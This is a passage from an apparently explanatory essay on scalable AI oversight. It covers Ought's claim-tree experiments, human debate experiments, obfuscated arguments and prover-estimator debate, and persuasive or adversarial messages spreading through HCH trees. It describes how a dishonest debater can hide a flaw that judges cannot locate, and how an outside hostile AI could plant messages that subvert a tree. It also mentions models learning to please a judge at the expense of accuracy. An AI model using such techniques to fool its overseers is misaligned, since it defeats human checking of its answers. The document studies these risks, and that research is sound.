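| 4 | 40 | under 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 121 | practically zero | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1.7 billion | practically zero | 1 in 2 billion |

One objection is that p won't stay the same, and Ought's results support it. A depth-1 tree has only one step, and its recall was 36 percent. If each step at depth 2 had passed equally often, recall there would have been about 1 percent, but it was 42 percent. Much of the improvement probably comes from the settings, since Ought required far more confidence from the judges at depth 1 than at depth 2. But some of it might be because smaller steps are easier to judge. Ought released its full dataset, so anyone could apply the same settings to both depths and see how much of the difference remains.

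More lenient settings can bring the pass rate close to the required level. If a step fails only when the 25th percentile of its estimates is below 25 percent, just one of the 24 true claims at depth 2 is rejected. That implies a pass rate of about 99 percent per step, although an estimate based on a single failure is very uncertain. Recall at depth 5 would be around 29 percent. But 16 of the 25 false claims also pass with these settings. Judges would have to get better at telling good steps from bad ones, because greater leniency also lets bad steps through.

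Ought blames complicated steps for eight of its nine false positives, and proposes simpler steps in larger trees as the remedy. If splitting a step into three makes each part easy enough, a deep tree can be more reliable than a shallow one even though it has more steps that can fail. For depth 5, the failure rate per step would have to fall from 19 percent to 0.7 percent, a factor of about 26. This seems possible for failures caused by difficulty, but less plausible for those caused by carelessness, which doesn't disappear when the task becomes simple. Ought concluded in 2019 that participants make mistakes regardless of skill.

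The depth-2 settings are especially vulnerable to careless judges. With seven or eight estimates per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so almost any judge can veto a claim. If the estimates were independent, a recall of 0.42 at depth 2 means that roughly 3 percent of them fell below the threshold. For the same recall at depth 5, that share would have to be about 0.1 percent. A higher percentile would stop one careless judge from vetoing a claim, and voting among several judges can make such errors very rare. Neither would help with the high-school activists, because the judges there were wrong for the same reason.

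It is also unclear what a depth-5 tree about a single film review would contain. If each of its 81 lowest steps had 200 characters of supporting quotes, the quotes would total more than three times the length of a 5,000-character review. Ought had longer texts in mind, up to collections of books. But claims about a collection of books require more inference than claims about one page, which could make the steps harder again. Ought says its results may reveal little about such claims, because the claims it tested were close to the text. So the pass rate for film reviews could underestimate or overestimate the pass rate for deep trees.

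The calculation also depends on the weakest-link rule, which HCH doesn't have to follow. A person who receives one doubtful sub-answer and four convincing ones can ignore the doubtful one or ask about it again. True conclusions are then much less likely to be rejected over a single doubtful step, but a false claim no longer has to fail when judges recognize one bad step. That is the rule's main protection, though it doesn't help when a long argument has a flaw nobody can find.

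### How the program ended

Ought's list of posts includes no later claim-tree study, so the prediction about depth 5 apparently went untested. Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, shortly before it published the results. It then built Elicit, first as a tool for forecasters and later as a research assistant. Repeating the experiment at depth 5, with the same 49 claims and the same number of judges per step, would have taken about 44,000 estimates instead of 1,552.

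Ought kept working on splitting tasks, later using language models to break reasoning into subtasks that are easier to carry out and check. It aimed to supervise how a model reaches an answer instead of only grading the result. But it no longer had a program for testing how well people split up reasoning as trees get deeper. Wei Dai commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that he didn't find the results very conclusive. He asked what had happened since and what the lack of further updates implied for alignment plans based on factored cognition, but nobody replied.

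A comment by Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggests that Ought's experiments may imply rather little. Another researcher, asking him about experiments with people, had pointed out that iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever get participants with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah agreed. He didn't expect a small number of people to manage it without extra tricks, and didn't think Ought had expected it either. He thought Ought had looked for experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than experiments whose failure would imply that factored cognition doesn't work.

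At the end of 2018, Ought called its experiments exploratory and said they were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. It wanted to be able to gather such evidence by mid-2019, and by October 2019 it considered that goal achieved. The experiments stopped about two months later.

Shah's explanation accounts for the choice of hard tasks, but it also means that years of mixed results barely count against the idea. A stronger test would need a task where factored cognition should work. Ought itself suggested one, arguments about arithmetic, to reduce disagreement between judges. Experimenters could fix the percentile and threshold in advance, build trees of depths 1 to 4, and measure how often judges reject a sound step or accept a bad one. If those error rates don't fall as the steps get smaller, there is little reason to expect depth 5 to do better.

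## Obfuscated arguments in human debate experiments

While Ought was testing claim trees, a team at OpenAI was testing debate, in which two experts argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The team fixed a series of problems but then found one it couldn't fix, that appears only when arguments get large.

### Debate as one path through a tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other while a human decides who wins. A debater supports an answer with a few subclaims, the opponent attacks one of them, and the next round is about that subclaim alone. This continues until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle directly. All the subclaims that could have come up form a tree much like HCH, but a debate follows only one path through it, so a tree of depth 20 takes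 only 20 rounds.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, compared amplification and debate in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). In amplification, a person choosing a travel destination would hand all the subtasks to a model. In debate, two models would each propose a destination and criticize the other's.

Following one path is enough only if the honest debater knows which path leads to the mistake. The original proof that debate can settle problems far too large for the judge assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always know. Real debaters have limited computing power and may not know, and nobody had established how much this would matter.

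### Debates about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of debate from the second half of 2019 in which people played the AI systems. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong answer by whatever means worked. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Judges had at most ten minutes, and the team wanted them to be right more than 90 percent of the time, so that honesty would have a clear advantage, not just a statistically detectable one.

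The early free-text debates fell short of this, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject, so the team introduced rounds that each dealt with a single disputed claim.

Dishonest debaters then began using ambiguous terms. In a puzzle about an iceberg containing air, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. A debater could use one meaning to argue that the iceberg's displacement increases and the other to argue that the water spills over. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose a convenient definition. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the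 players agreed to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side.

Further rules dealt with stalling and arguments that were misleading even though their parts were true. Each of these tricks had shown up in debates of only a few rounds, which counts in favor of small experiments.

### A mistake that neither side can find

An early sign of the remaining problem came when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. Barnes believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent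 couldn't point to a flaw.

A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the debater's wrong answer were correct, and is otherwise about 50 percent likely to be true. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. One of these two steps may well be false, but the opponent can't tell which. The debater defends each step in the same way, and repeats this down the tree.

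Barnes and Christiano give an exact version in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that has a 50 percent chance of being true as far as either debater knows. The argument for F has two steps:

(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F

If A is true, step 2 is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, step 1 is false. Now take another uncertain statement, B, and replace step 1 with two smaller steps:

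(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

Both hold if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one fails, and B determines which. Splitting step 2 in the same way gives four steps, of which exactly one is false. After k levels there are 2^k steps, and still only one is false. The honest debater knows that F is false, but can truthfully say only that each step has a 1 in 2^k chance of being the false one.

With nothing better to go on, the honest debater has to choose a path at random. The number of separate debates needed for a 95 percent chance of finding the false step then grows as follows:

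| Levels | Steps | Chance that a given step is false | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | about 3,070 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in a million | about 3.1 million |

A flaw is hard to hide in a three-level argument, because a judge who can assess single steps could read all eight. Even if the debate comes down to a true step, the judge can see that the debaters' estimates differ, since one calls the step certain and the other gives it an 87.5 percent chance of being true. At ten levels the honest estimate is 99.9 percent, and the judge would need to be extremely precise to tell that from certainty. Barnes and Christiano found that judges of their honest physics arguments would often have needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a step, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. Ought's judges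 disagreed widely about much simpler steps.

The contrast is even sharper if an argument contains several false steps, say eight spread evenly over the tree. With three levels, every path ends at a false step, so the honest debater wins every time. With ten levels, a random path reaches a false step in only one of 128 debates on average. Barnes and colleagues had already noticed this threshold in a counting problem, where random choices probably miss every error once there are many more rounds than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors. A team that tested only such arguments with three levels would therefore see the honest debater win every time and have no warning of the failure at ten levels.

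### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

Many true conclusions need long arguments in which one mistake would be fatal, so a cautious judge who refused to believe any such argument could not accept those conclusions. A dishonest opponent can say of a sound million-step argument that each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, so there is probably a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears the same exchange as before with the roles reversed. Checking individual steps would rarely show the judge which argument is sound, because almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are correct too.

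Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A standard test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A debater who claims it is prime can say that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. An opponent who could reliably tell which half was wrong could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof of the test is much easier than factoring. They couldn't find a similar rebuttal to the physics arguments. The honest physics arguments were also long, with around 30 nodes in some trees before they had worked out even half of the branches.

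An expert's own reasons for an answer may be much shorter, but they often rest on concepts and instincts that a layperson doesn't share. Spelling them out in steps the judge can follow may produce an argument that neither the judge nor the expert can take in as a whole. *Thinking Physics* puzzles are small problems for a physicist, yet their explanations already grew this large, which is a bad sign for harder questions.

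Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if checking its steps at random would reveal a flaw. This holds if the argument is fairly small, or if it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. But when there is enough time to check every step, the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and have a trained model check it.

The evidence is a method and a handful of worked examples, with no count of how often judges fell for such arguments. One commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these trees and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The logic example proves that such arguments exist, but it is much less certain how often they would arise in ordinary subjects.

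### What carries over to HCH

Mistakes are harder to hide in a full HCH tree than in a debate because every branch of the tree is explored. If a node asks whether RSA-2048 has any factors and its copies divide up all the smaller numbers, one copy will find a factor and report it. This requires an enormous number of nodes, which debate was meant to avoid.

Iterated amplification doesn't run the whole tree either, because its model answers each subquestion directly. When a commenter asked what obfuscated arguments mean for amplification, the reply was that the equivalent is a way of splitting a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. We can't always tell a tree like that, with a wrong answer at the top, from a good tree with a right answer unless we expand the whole tree.

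The logic example shows what could go wrong when a node combines such answers. Suppose it asks about each of 1,024 steps, and every copy correctly replies that its step is 99.9 percent likely to be true. If the node treats these replies as independent and multiplies them, it gives the false conclusion a probability of about 37 percent. If the copies round their replies to "true", the node becomes certain of the false conclusion. The correct probability is zero because of how the steps are related, which no single reply shows. The debate rules required each answer to take account of the earlier ones. A node in HCH could do the same by including earlier answers in its next question, if it realized it needed to.

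On the other hand, nobody in HCH is trying to win. A debater constructs an obfuscated argument by working backwards from a wrong answer, while a person at an HCH node starts with a question and tries to answer it. That person could still go wrong by accident. Someone who thought of Bernoulli's principle before perpetual motion might sincerely conclude that one pipe squirts further, and Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years. Such accidents are presumably much rarer than deliberate attempts, but we can't tell how much rarer from the experiments, because one debater was always assigned to be dishonest. A wrong answer might also spread through HCH because it is persuasive, even with no opponent promoting it.

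In the Bernoulli debate, the honest side at least knew that the argument was wrong. HCH has no built-in opponent, so a node that receives only the argument's conclusion has no reason to suspect it unless it asks another copy to object.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into q subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She is rewarded only if she gets the direction right, and the reward depends on how wrong he was.

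Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among q, and neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, he is off by at most 1/q². Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always do about this well, on average over many questions, using not much more computation than Alice. But the computation he needs grows exponentially with q, so the proof is only useful when each claim has few subclaims.

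An honest Alice may also lose, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim of a correct argument. To rule this out, her argument has to be stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of error, the probability that the main conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies support that conclusion, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ = 4. If an argument has 99 steps and all of them have to hold, ρ = 99. The original paper had a mistake in its definition of stability, and therefore in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it.

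Those three and Brown-Cohen have since published a simpler protocol. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. If Alice is lying, he catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d in a debate of depth d. This holds for every individual question. With 99 subclaims per claim, the guarantee allows for the following number of debates, on average, before he catches her:

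| Argument | ρ | Depth 3 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds support the claim, majority decides | 4 | 64 | about 1 million | about 10^12 |
| 50 of 99 support it, majority decides | 50 | 125,000 | about 10^17 | about 10^34 |
| All 99 must hold | 99 | 970,299 | about 10^20 | about 10^40 |

So stability makes an enormous difference, but depth still matters. Even if all 99 subclaims support a claim that needs only a majority, ρ is about 2, and 20 levels of such arguments would take more than 800,000 debates. In a test at depth 3, the number of debates needed would seem small.

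Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for it. OpenAI's team therefore couldn't have solved the problem for fragile arguments by adding another rule to a protocol of this kind. When every step of an argument has to hold and there is no sturdier argument for the same conclusion, finding a hidden flaw takes about as much work as checking the whole tree.

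Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. The difficulty had always been to accept honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same, and a judge could already stay safe by ignoring both. Barnes's view seems right for mathematical proofs and other long chains of reasoning. The new protocols help most where many independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, and Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they haven't settled how many questions are like that. They and their co-authors suggest, as one option, having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and debating only the rest.

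Experiments with language models have so far tested other aspects of debate. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that training with debate on mathematics tasks made models less likely to learn to please the judge at the expense of accuracy. *debate with self play best of n optimization* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters on coding, puzzle and formal mathematics tasks, and found that more depth helped, because adding rounds reduced overfitting to the judge. But an extra round helps against a judge's weaknesses only if a debater can point out what the judge missed, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows where the flaw is.

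Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover-estimator debate, using reading-comprehension questions. The models had one to eight billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they mostly failed to learn. In the main experiment, with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the prover hardly changed its behavior. Subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the models learn in training, though they also list the models' small size as a limitation. They kept the trees shallow to save computation and didn't measure obfuscation. They recommend testing deep trees with deliberately hidden flaws, but only after models have learned to play the shallow game.

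## Persuasive answers that spread up the tree

John Wentworth argued in 2022 that a deep HCH tree could deliver an answer as persuasive as one designed to persuade, even though nobody in the tree has a dishonest debater's motive to mislead in order to win. For this to happen, people only need to repeat some messages more readily than others.

In Wentworth's example, someone far down the tree ignores the question they received and returns a message that the person asking the top question "urgently needs to know X", followed by an argument for X. The person one level up may have only wanted the date of a treaty. They might discard the message, or they might find the argument gripping and put it in their own answer. The next reader has the same choice. The message can spread even if X is false, because how far it travels depends on how much people want to pass it on, which Wentworth calls its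 memetic fitness.

In a very large tree, persuasive answers spread from many places. People who read sub-answers from different branches don't have room to repeat everything, so the more compelling messages go further. The person at the top may then read a message selected from trillions because it was compelling. Even a slight advantage matters a lot, because it compounds at every level.

Persuasive answers can spread without any node intending harm. The person who wrote the first message may sincerely believe that X is urgent, and each reader may pass it on because it seems important. Wentworth links this to "unconscious economics", the idea that competition favors whatever behavior is rewarded, whether or not anyone intends it. People also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more convincing and helps them spread further up the tree.

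In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano made his plan depend on combining agents without adding harmful optimization. Selection among messages is a kind of optimization that nobody adds on purpose. Christiano once told Wei Dai that "weird memetic patterns" were among his larger concerns about amplification. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he says the problem can probably be solved by making groups as well as individuals harder to corrupt, but that the tools to analyze it are missing.

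### Whether shared aims would prevent it

Wei Dai argued that most organizational inefficiencies disappear when everyone shares the same aims. HCH also supplies unlimited free labor, and he asked why shared aims and free labor together wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth's first answer was that people with the same aims still have to find out what each other's work is worth. Another commenter supported him with an example from a shared house, where early in the pandemic the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked but would pay the house a dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Even though they all trusted each other to report honestly, the prices saved them a lot of negotiation. Wei Dai accepted the point, but replied that coordination that takes a lot of work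 isn't necessarily a big problem for a tree with unlimited free labor.

The spread of persuasive messages is a better answer to his question, because free labor makes that problem worse. Adding nodes creates more chances for a compelling message to arise, and adding levels creates more rounds of selection. Rohin Shah agreed that this could be a major problem for HCH, but he didn't think great real-world evidence showed that the effect is strong enough by itself to make teams not worthwhile.

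Another commenter suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because its members rarely test anything, and proposed a tree of people in science labs who could run experiments on many of their subquestions. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about such a tree. A false claim about a chemical would often fail its first test and spread no further. Experiments help less against a message about what the top asker ought to value. Wentworth also expects people to avoid, without quite meaning to, tests they think would prove them wrong.

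The same commenter asked whether Wentworth would still expect things to go badly if he could pick the people. Wentworth imagined using copies of himself. He thought they would mostly refuse to form an HCH tree and would organize into small teams with forums and bounties instead. He didn't think selection among messages would cripple them, because they would watch for it, but he wasn't confident. He was much more pessimistic about the vast majority of other people. He also distrusted his optimism, because most people probably believe copies of themselves would avoid the failures of real institutions, and he thought most of them were wrong.

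So even Wentworth doesn't regard the takeover as inevitable. It depends on how readily the person in the tree repeats things.

### A simple model of spread

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each node writes a certain message spontaneously with probability m. It also reads b sub-answers, and each one containing the message leads the node to repeat it with probability s, the pass-on rate. Let x(d) be the probability that the top answer of a tree of depth d contains the message.

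A node at the bottom has no sub-answers, so x(0) = m. A node higher up returns a clean answer only if it doesn't write the message spontaneously and none of its b sub-answers leads it to repeat the message. Therefore

x(d+1) = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − s·x(d))^b

While the message is rare, this is approximately

x(d+1) ≈ m + bs·x(d)

so the product bs is the factor by which the message multiplies from one level to the next. It plays the same role as the average number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic. If bs is below 1, the contributions from lower levels shrink, and the probability at the top settles at about m/(1 − bs) however deep the tree is. If bs is above 1, the message keeps growing until it is so common that many nodes read it in several sub-answers at once, which adds little because a node can only repeat it once.

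With b = 5 and m equal to one in a million, the probability that the top answer contains the message is:

| Depth | s = 0.1 (bs = 0.5) | s = 0.25 (bs = 1.25) | s = 0.4 (bs = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in a million | 4 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 10 | 2 in a million | 43 in a million | 0.2% |
| 15 | 2 in a million | 138 in a million | 6% |
| 19 | 2 in a million | 343 in a million | 54% |
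| 30 | 2 in a million | 0.4% | 89% |

At depth 2, the three messages look equally harmless. A team that ran 1,000 trees of this depth, at 15 minutes per node, would need 7,750 hours of work and have a 0.7 percent chance of seeing even the most infectious message in a top answer. At depth 19, that message appears in more than half of all top answers.

Rarity gives little protection against infectious messages. If the most infectious message arises once in a billion nodes instead of once in a million, its share passes one half near level 29 instead of level 19, and it still settles at 89 percent.

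The threshold for s is 1/b, so the number of subquestions matters as much as the depth. A message spreads if people repeat it more than 33 percent of the time when b = 3, more than 20 percent when b = 5, and more than 1 percent with the 100 copies that Ought asked its readers to imagine. A message with s = 0.25 would die out in a tree with three subquestions per node but spread in a tree with five, so an experimenter who saves money by allowing fewer subquestions could miss the problem at any depth. In practice s probably falls as b rises, because someone who reads 100 sub-answers can repeat only a little of each.

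That limit on space also suggests that a message doesn't have to be extraordinary to spread. If all answers have ten sentences and each node fills its answer with ten of the 50 sentences in its five sub-answers, the average sentence has a pass-on rate of 20 percent, exactly the threshold. Real nodes also rephrase, combine and add things of their own, which lowers the average, but a message that is a few times as repeatable as an ordinary sentence could still spread.

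A defense can work without catching every copy of the message. If a second person checks each answer and removes the message more than half the time, an s of 0.4 falls below 0.2 and the message stays rare at every depth. This is much easier than eliminating a one-in-a-million failure. But in HCH the checker is another copy of the same person, who may find the message just as compelling.

### Measuring the pass-on rate

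A shallow experiment can measure s directly. The experimenter plants a message in one of five sub-answers, gives all five to a reader, and checks whether the reader's own answer repeats it. If 80 of 200 readers repeat the message, the 95 percent confidence interval for s is about 0.33 to 0.47, well above the threshold of 0.2 for b = 5. The experiment doesn't require building a deep tree or waiting for a one-in-a-million event. It needs more readers when s is closer to the threshold, and distinguishing an s of 0.25 from 0.2 would require several hundred.

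This only works for messages that someone has thought of. If experimenters test 1,000 messages and find none above the threshold, up to 0.3 percent of messages of the same kind could still be above it, and a 20-level tree produces about 10^14 answers. The extreme messages matter most, and experimenters are least likely to have included them. Testing 1,000 messages on 200 readers each would also take 50,000 hours at 15 minutes per reading. Language models cost much less to use as subjects, and researchers have started to measure how messages spread among them.

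The test also has to use the person whom the tree will copy, and show them the message in many different contexts, because HCH consists of copies of one person and the 200 volunteers are different people. An average s of 10 percent, well below the threshold, could mean that one volunteer in ten always repeats the message and the others never do. A tree made from one of the volunteers who always repeat it would have an s of 100 percent.

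The model also assumes that a node's sub-answers contain the message independently of each other. If a topic tends to prompt the message in all five sub-answers or in none, the copies go to the same reader, who can pass the message on only once. In the extreme case, with s = 0.4, a reader who sees all five copies repeats the message 92 percent of the time, so it becomes slightly less common with each level instead of doubling. Such clustering also makes an average m misleading, because the message may be far more common under some top questions than others.

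Another assumption is that each copy of the message has its own separate chance of persuading the reader. Suppose instead that people ignore the message when only one sub-answer contains it but always repeat it when two or more do. With b = 5, the message dies out if it starts in fewer than about 13 percent of sub-answers and takes over if it starts in more. An experimenter who planted it in one sub-answer would measure a pass-on rate of zero. That would correctly predict what happens to a message that starts by chance, but not to one that many nodes pick up from the same outside source.

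Finally, s may change from level to level. A warning for the top asker might seem irrelevant to someone working on the date of a treaty but very relevant to someone two levels from the top. Readers may also garble the message as they repeat it, although some patterns might repair themselves. An experimenter can vary the questions and plant garbled versions of the message, but has to guess what the message would look like after 15 levels.

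### Questions that change a person's mind about the task

The people in Wentworth's example keep trying to help. David Udell, who wrote about HCH as a doctoral student in philosophy, was concerned with messages that make people stop trying to help. He defines an adversarial question as one that changes a person's goals so much that they no longer answer in good faith. A person whose goals have changed this way may then try to convert others, which puts s close to 1. In the model above, with b = 5 and one conversion per million nodes, such a message reaches the top of a 9-level tree about 91 percent of the time.

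Udell's mildest examples are ideological arguments. Political manifestos, for instance, have led many people to abandon their old goals. Udell thinks a carefully chosen researcher who expects such arguments could resist most of them.

Udell is more worried about threats. Suppose a node runs an automated theorem prover to check for unforeseen consequences of its ideas, and receives a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of it unless it acts in a certain way. Nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this kind, but Udell points out that this only shows such arguments are uncommon among the ideas people have explored so far. Unexplored ideas might include short strings of apparent nonsense that change how a reader's mind works, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure.

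He expects few conversions as long as the nodes think in ordinary human ways, because people have written few texts of this kind in all of history. That sample is large, since about 100 billion people have ever lived. At only 20 years each, their lives total two trillion years, which is nearly 600 times the work in a 20-level tree but less than the work in a 25-level tree. But most of those people weren't doing research, and none of them read answers that condensed the work of trillions of others. We also can't infer from the historical record what a powerful computer search might find. Udell compares the difference to that between picking library books at random and reading books that an opponent has selected.

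Udell's first defense is a set of rules for the person whom the tree imitates, who agrees never to run an unrestricted search and to reply "unable to safely answer this question" to questions about politics or decision theory. A second set of nodes could read the others' work and remove any nodes that show signs of conversion, which would roughly double the computation. He concluded that the problem is tractable, as long as HCH declines some questions and runs more slowly.

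A commenter objected that a model trained on someone who follows the rules may still break them when it meets a stronger reason to do so than any in its training data. This is again a problem of extrapolation, since such reasons would appear in deep trees. Wei Dai objected to the refusals themselves, arguing that if HCH avoids politics, it can't help people make moral and social progress as fast as technical progress. Udell accepted this. He thinks people reason hopelessly badly about politics, and he would leave such questions to a later system that HCH had helped design.

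Wei Dai's more serious objection is that a hostile AI outside the tree could search for and find a message that looks innocent but causes some part of the tree to produce an adversarial question. Udell had assumed that nobody is attacking HCH, so it only has to avoid running dangerous searches itself. Udell replied that in the world he had in mind, no AI-assisted adversaries had access to HCH yet.

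That assumption matters a great deal for extrapolation, because an attacker can raise m. If one node in a thousand consults a page the attacker wrote, a message with s = 0.4 passes one half after about nine levels instead of 19. The attacker can also search for the message with the highest s, so testing random messages is weak evidence about the one the attacker will use.

Shah and Wei Dai had disagreed earlier about how well people would resist this kind of search. Shah pointed out that people can reason explicitly and know what they don't know, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. He thought this might be enough against other humans much of the time, and mentioned Nazism and cults as cases where it failed. He doubted that it would work against a much stronger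 optimizer.

### Limiting what a node can read

Udell's remaining defense is to limit message length, so that a persuaded node can't send its parent the argument that persuaded it. The idea comes from Christiano's work on security amplification, the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano defines kᴬ as the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ as the complexity of the foundational questions, which are too simple to split further. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, a group can break a question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces that are all too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Christiano would then build a group out of such groups, and repeat this until any remaining attack is too complex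 for anyone to find. Elsewhere he says each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack, since adding a fixed amount each time would be too slow.

For this to work, people have to handle messages they never read in full. Christiano gives the example of an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The agent receives a pointer to a list of words instead of the sentence itself, and a separate copy of the agent looks at each word and answers questions about it. Together, the copies could work out what the sentence means without any of them seeing the whole phrase.

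William Saunders of Ought worked out how short the messages would have to be. Christiano felt safe with about 10^8 possible inputs and unsafe with 10^30, which correspond to phrases of two words and about seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Udell puts Christiano's safe limit at a sentence of about six common words, but six words from a vocabulary of only 1,000 can form 10^18 combinations, most of them gibberish, which is well inside the range where Christiano was unsure. A tweet-length message of 280 characters allows about 10^400. The judges at the top of Ought's claim trees could read 400 characters, so those experiments tested a far less restricted system.

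A strict limit on inputs would make shallow experiments much more informative. If a node can receive only 10^8 different inputs, experimenters can in principle show the person every one and record what happens. At 30 seconds each, this would take 400 people working 40-hour weeks about a year. The results would apply at any depth, because no node in a deep tree could receive an input that the experimenters hadn't tried. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano says he would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful person. He suspects that even a little deliberate selection would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, which would help testers as well as attackers.

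Saunders also described the drawbacks of restricting the tree this way. A lookup table of a person's responses to every possible input could replace the person, so anyone who doubts that copies of a table could do a task should doubt that this kind of tree could. The tree loses whatever people know but can't explain, as in Christiano's translation example. Its designers also have to work out in advance how to split tasks safely, which a less restricted tree could partly leave to the people in it. Realizing this made Saunders more nervous about whether the approach would work. He warned readers not to apply Christiano's confidence, which was mainly in the restricted version, to the more intuitively appealing version in which people read and think freely.

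Shorter messages also make the tree larger, and probably deeper, because someone has to combine the pieces. The extra levels do no harm if the limit brings bs below 1, but otherwise they give a persuasive message more opportunities to multiply.

The limit may also be easier to get around than Udell assumed. A commenter pointed out that a converted node can persuade its parent over several messages. The first 280 characters only have to make the parent ask another question, and the reply can continue the argument. A test that shows people one short message at a time would miss this, unless each node forgets the earlier replies or the testers count the whole exchange as a single input.

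Some arguments might remain convincing however much the work of evaluating them is split up. Christiano imagines an attacker's argument that convinces him, and still does when he examines a summary of how he evaluated it, and then a summary of that examination. More rounds of security amplification would never make this attack harder. He has trouble thinking of a plausible example and isn't sure that an argument that passes every such check should count as an attack.

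Christiano proposed testing some of this with people. Experimenters would pick a simple idea and see whether a group can make good decisions without any member encountering it, even when someone chooses inputs meant to expose them to it. After a summer of experiments with a related programming project, he was more optimistic about such claims. He later added a note that splitting up messages this way can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

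A tree might be unsafe even if every individual in it is perfectly safe. Another commenter argued that a group passing pointers around can run any computer program, with the program's memory stored in messages that nobody reads as a whole. A harmful pattern could then spread through the structure of the computation without persuading anyone. In Christiano's simpler example, one node asks what the user wants and another asks which behavior would best achieve it. Both questions are sensible, but together they can turn an imperfect description of someone's values into a target that the system pursues without restraint. Testing either node on all 10^8 inputs would reveal nothing wrong.

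## Attractor states in a tree of identical people

The pass-on rate measures how often a reader repeats one particular message, but people seldom repeat anything word for word. In a speculative 2021 post about HCH, Charlie Steiner discussed patterns that survive rewording. He called them attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change step by step. An attractor is a set containing a small fraction of all possible messages, and a person who receives one message in the set produces another in the set.

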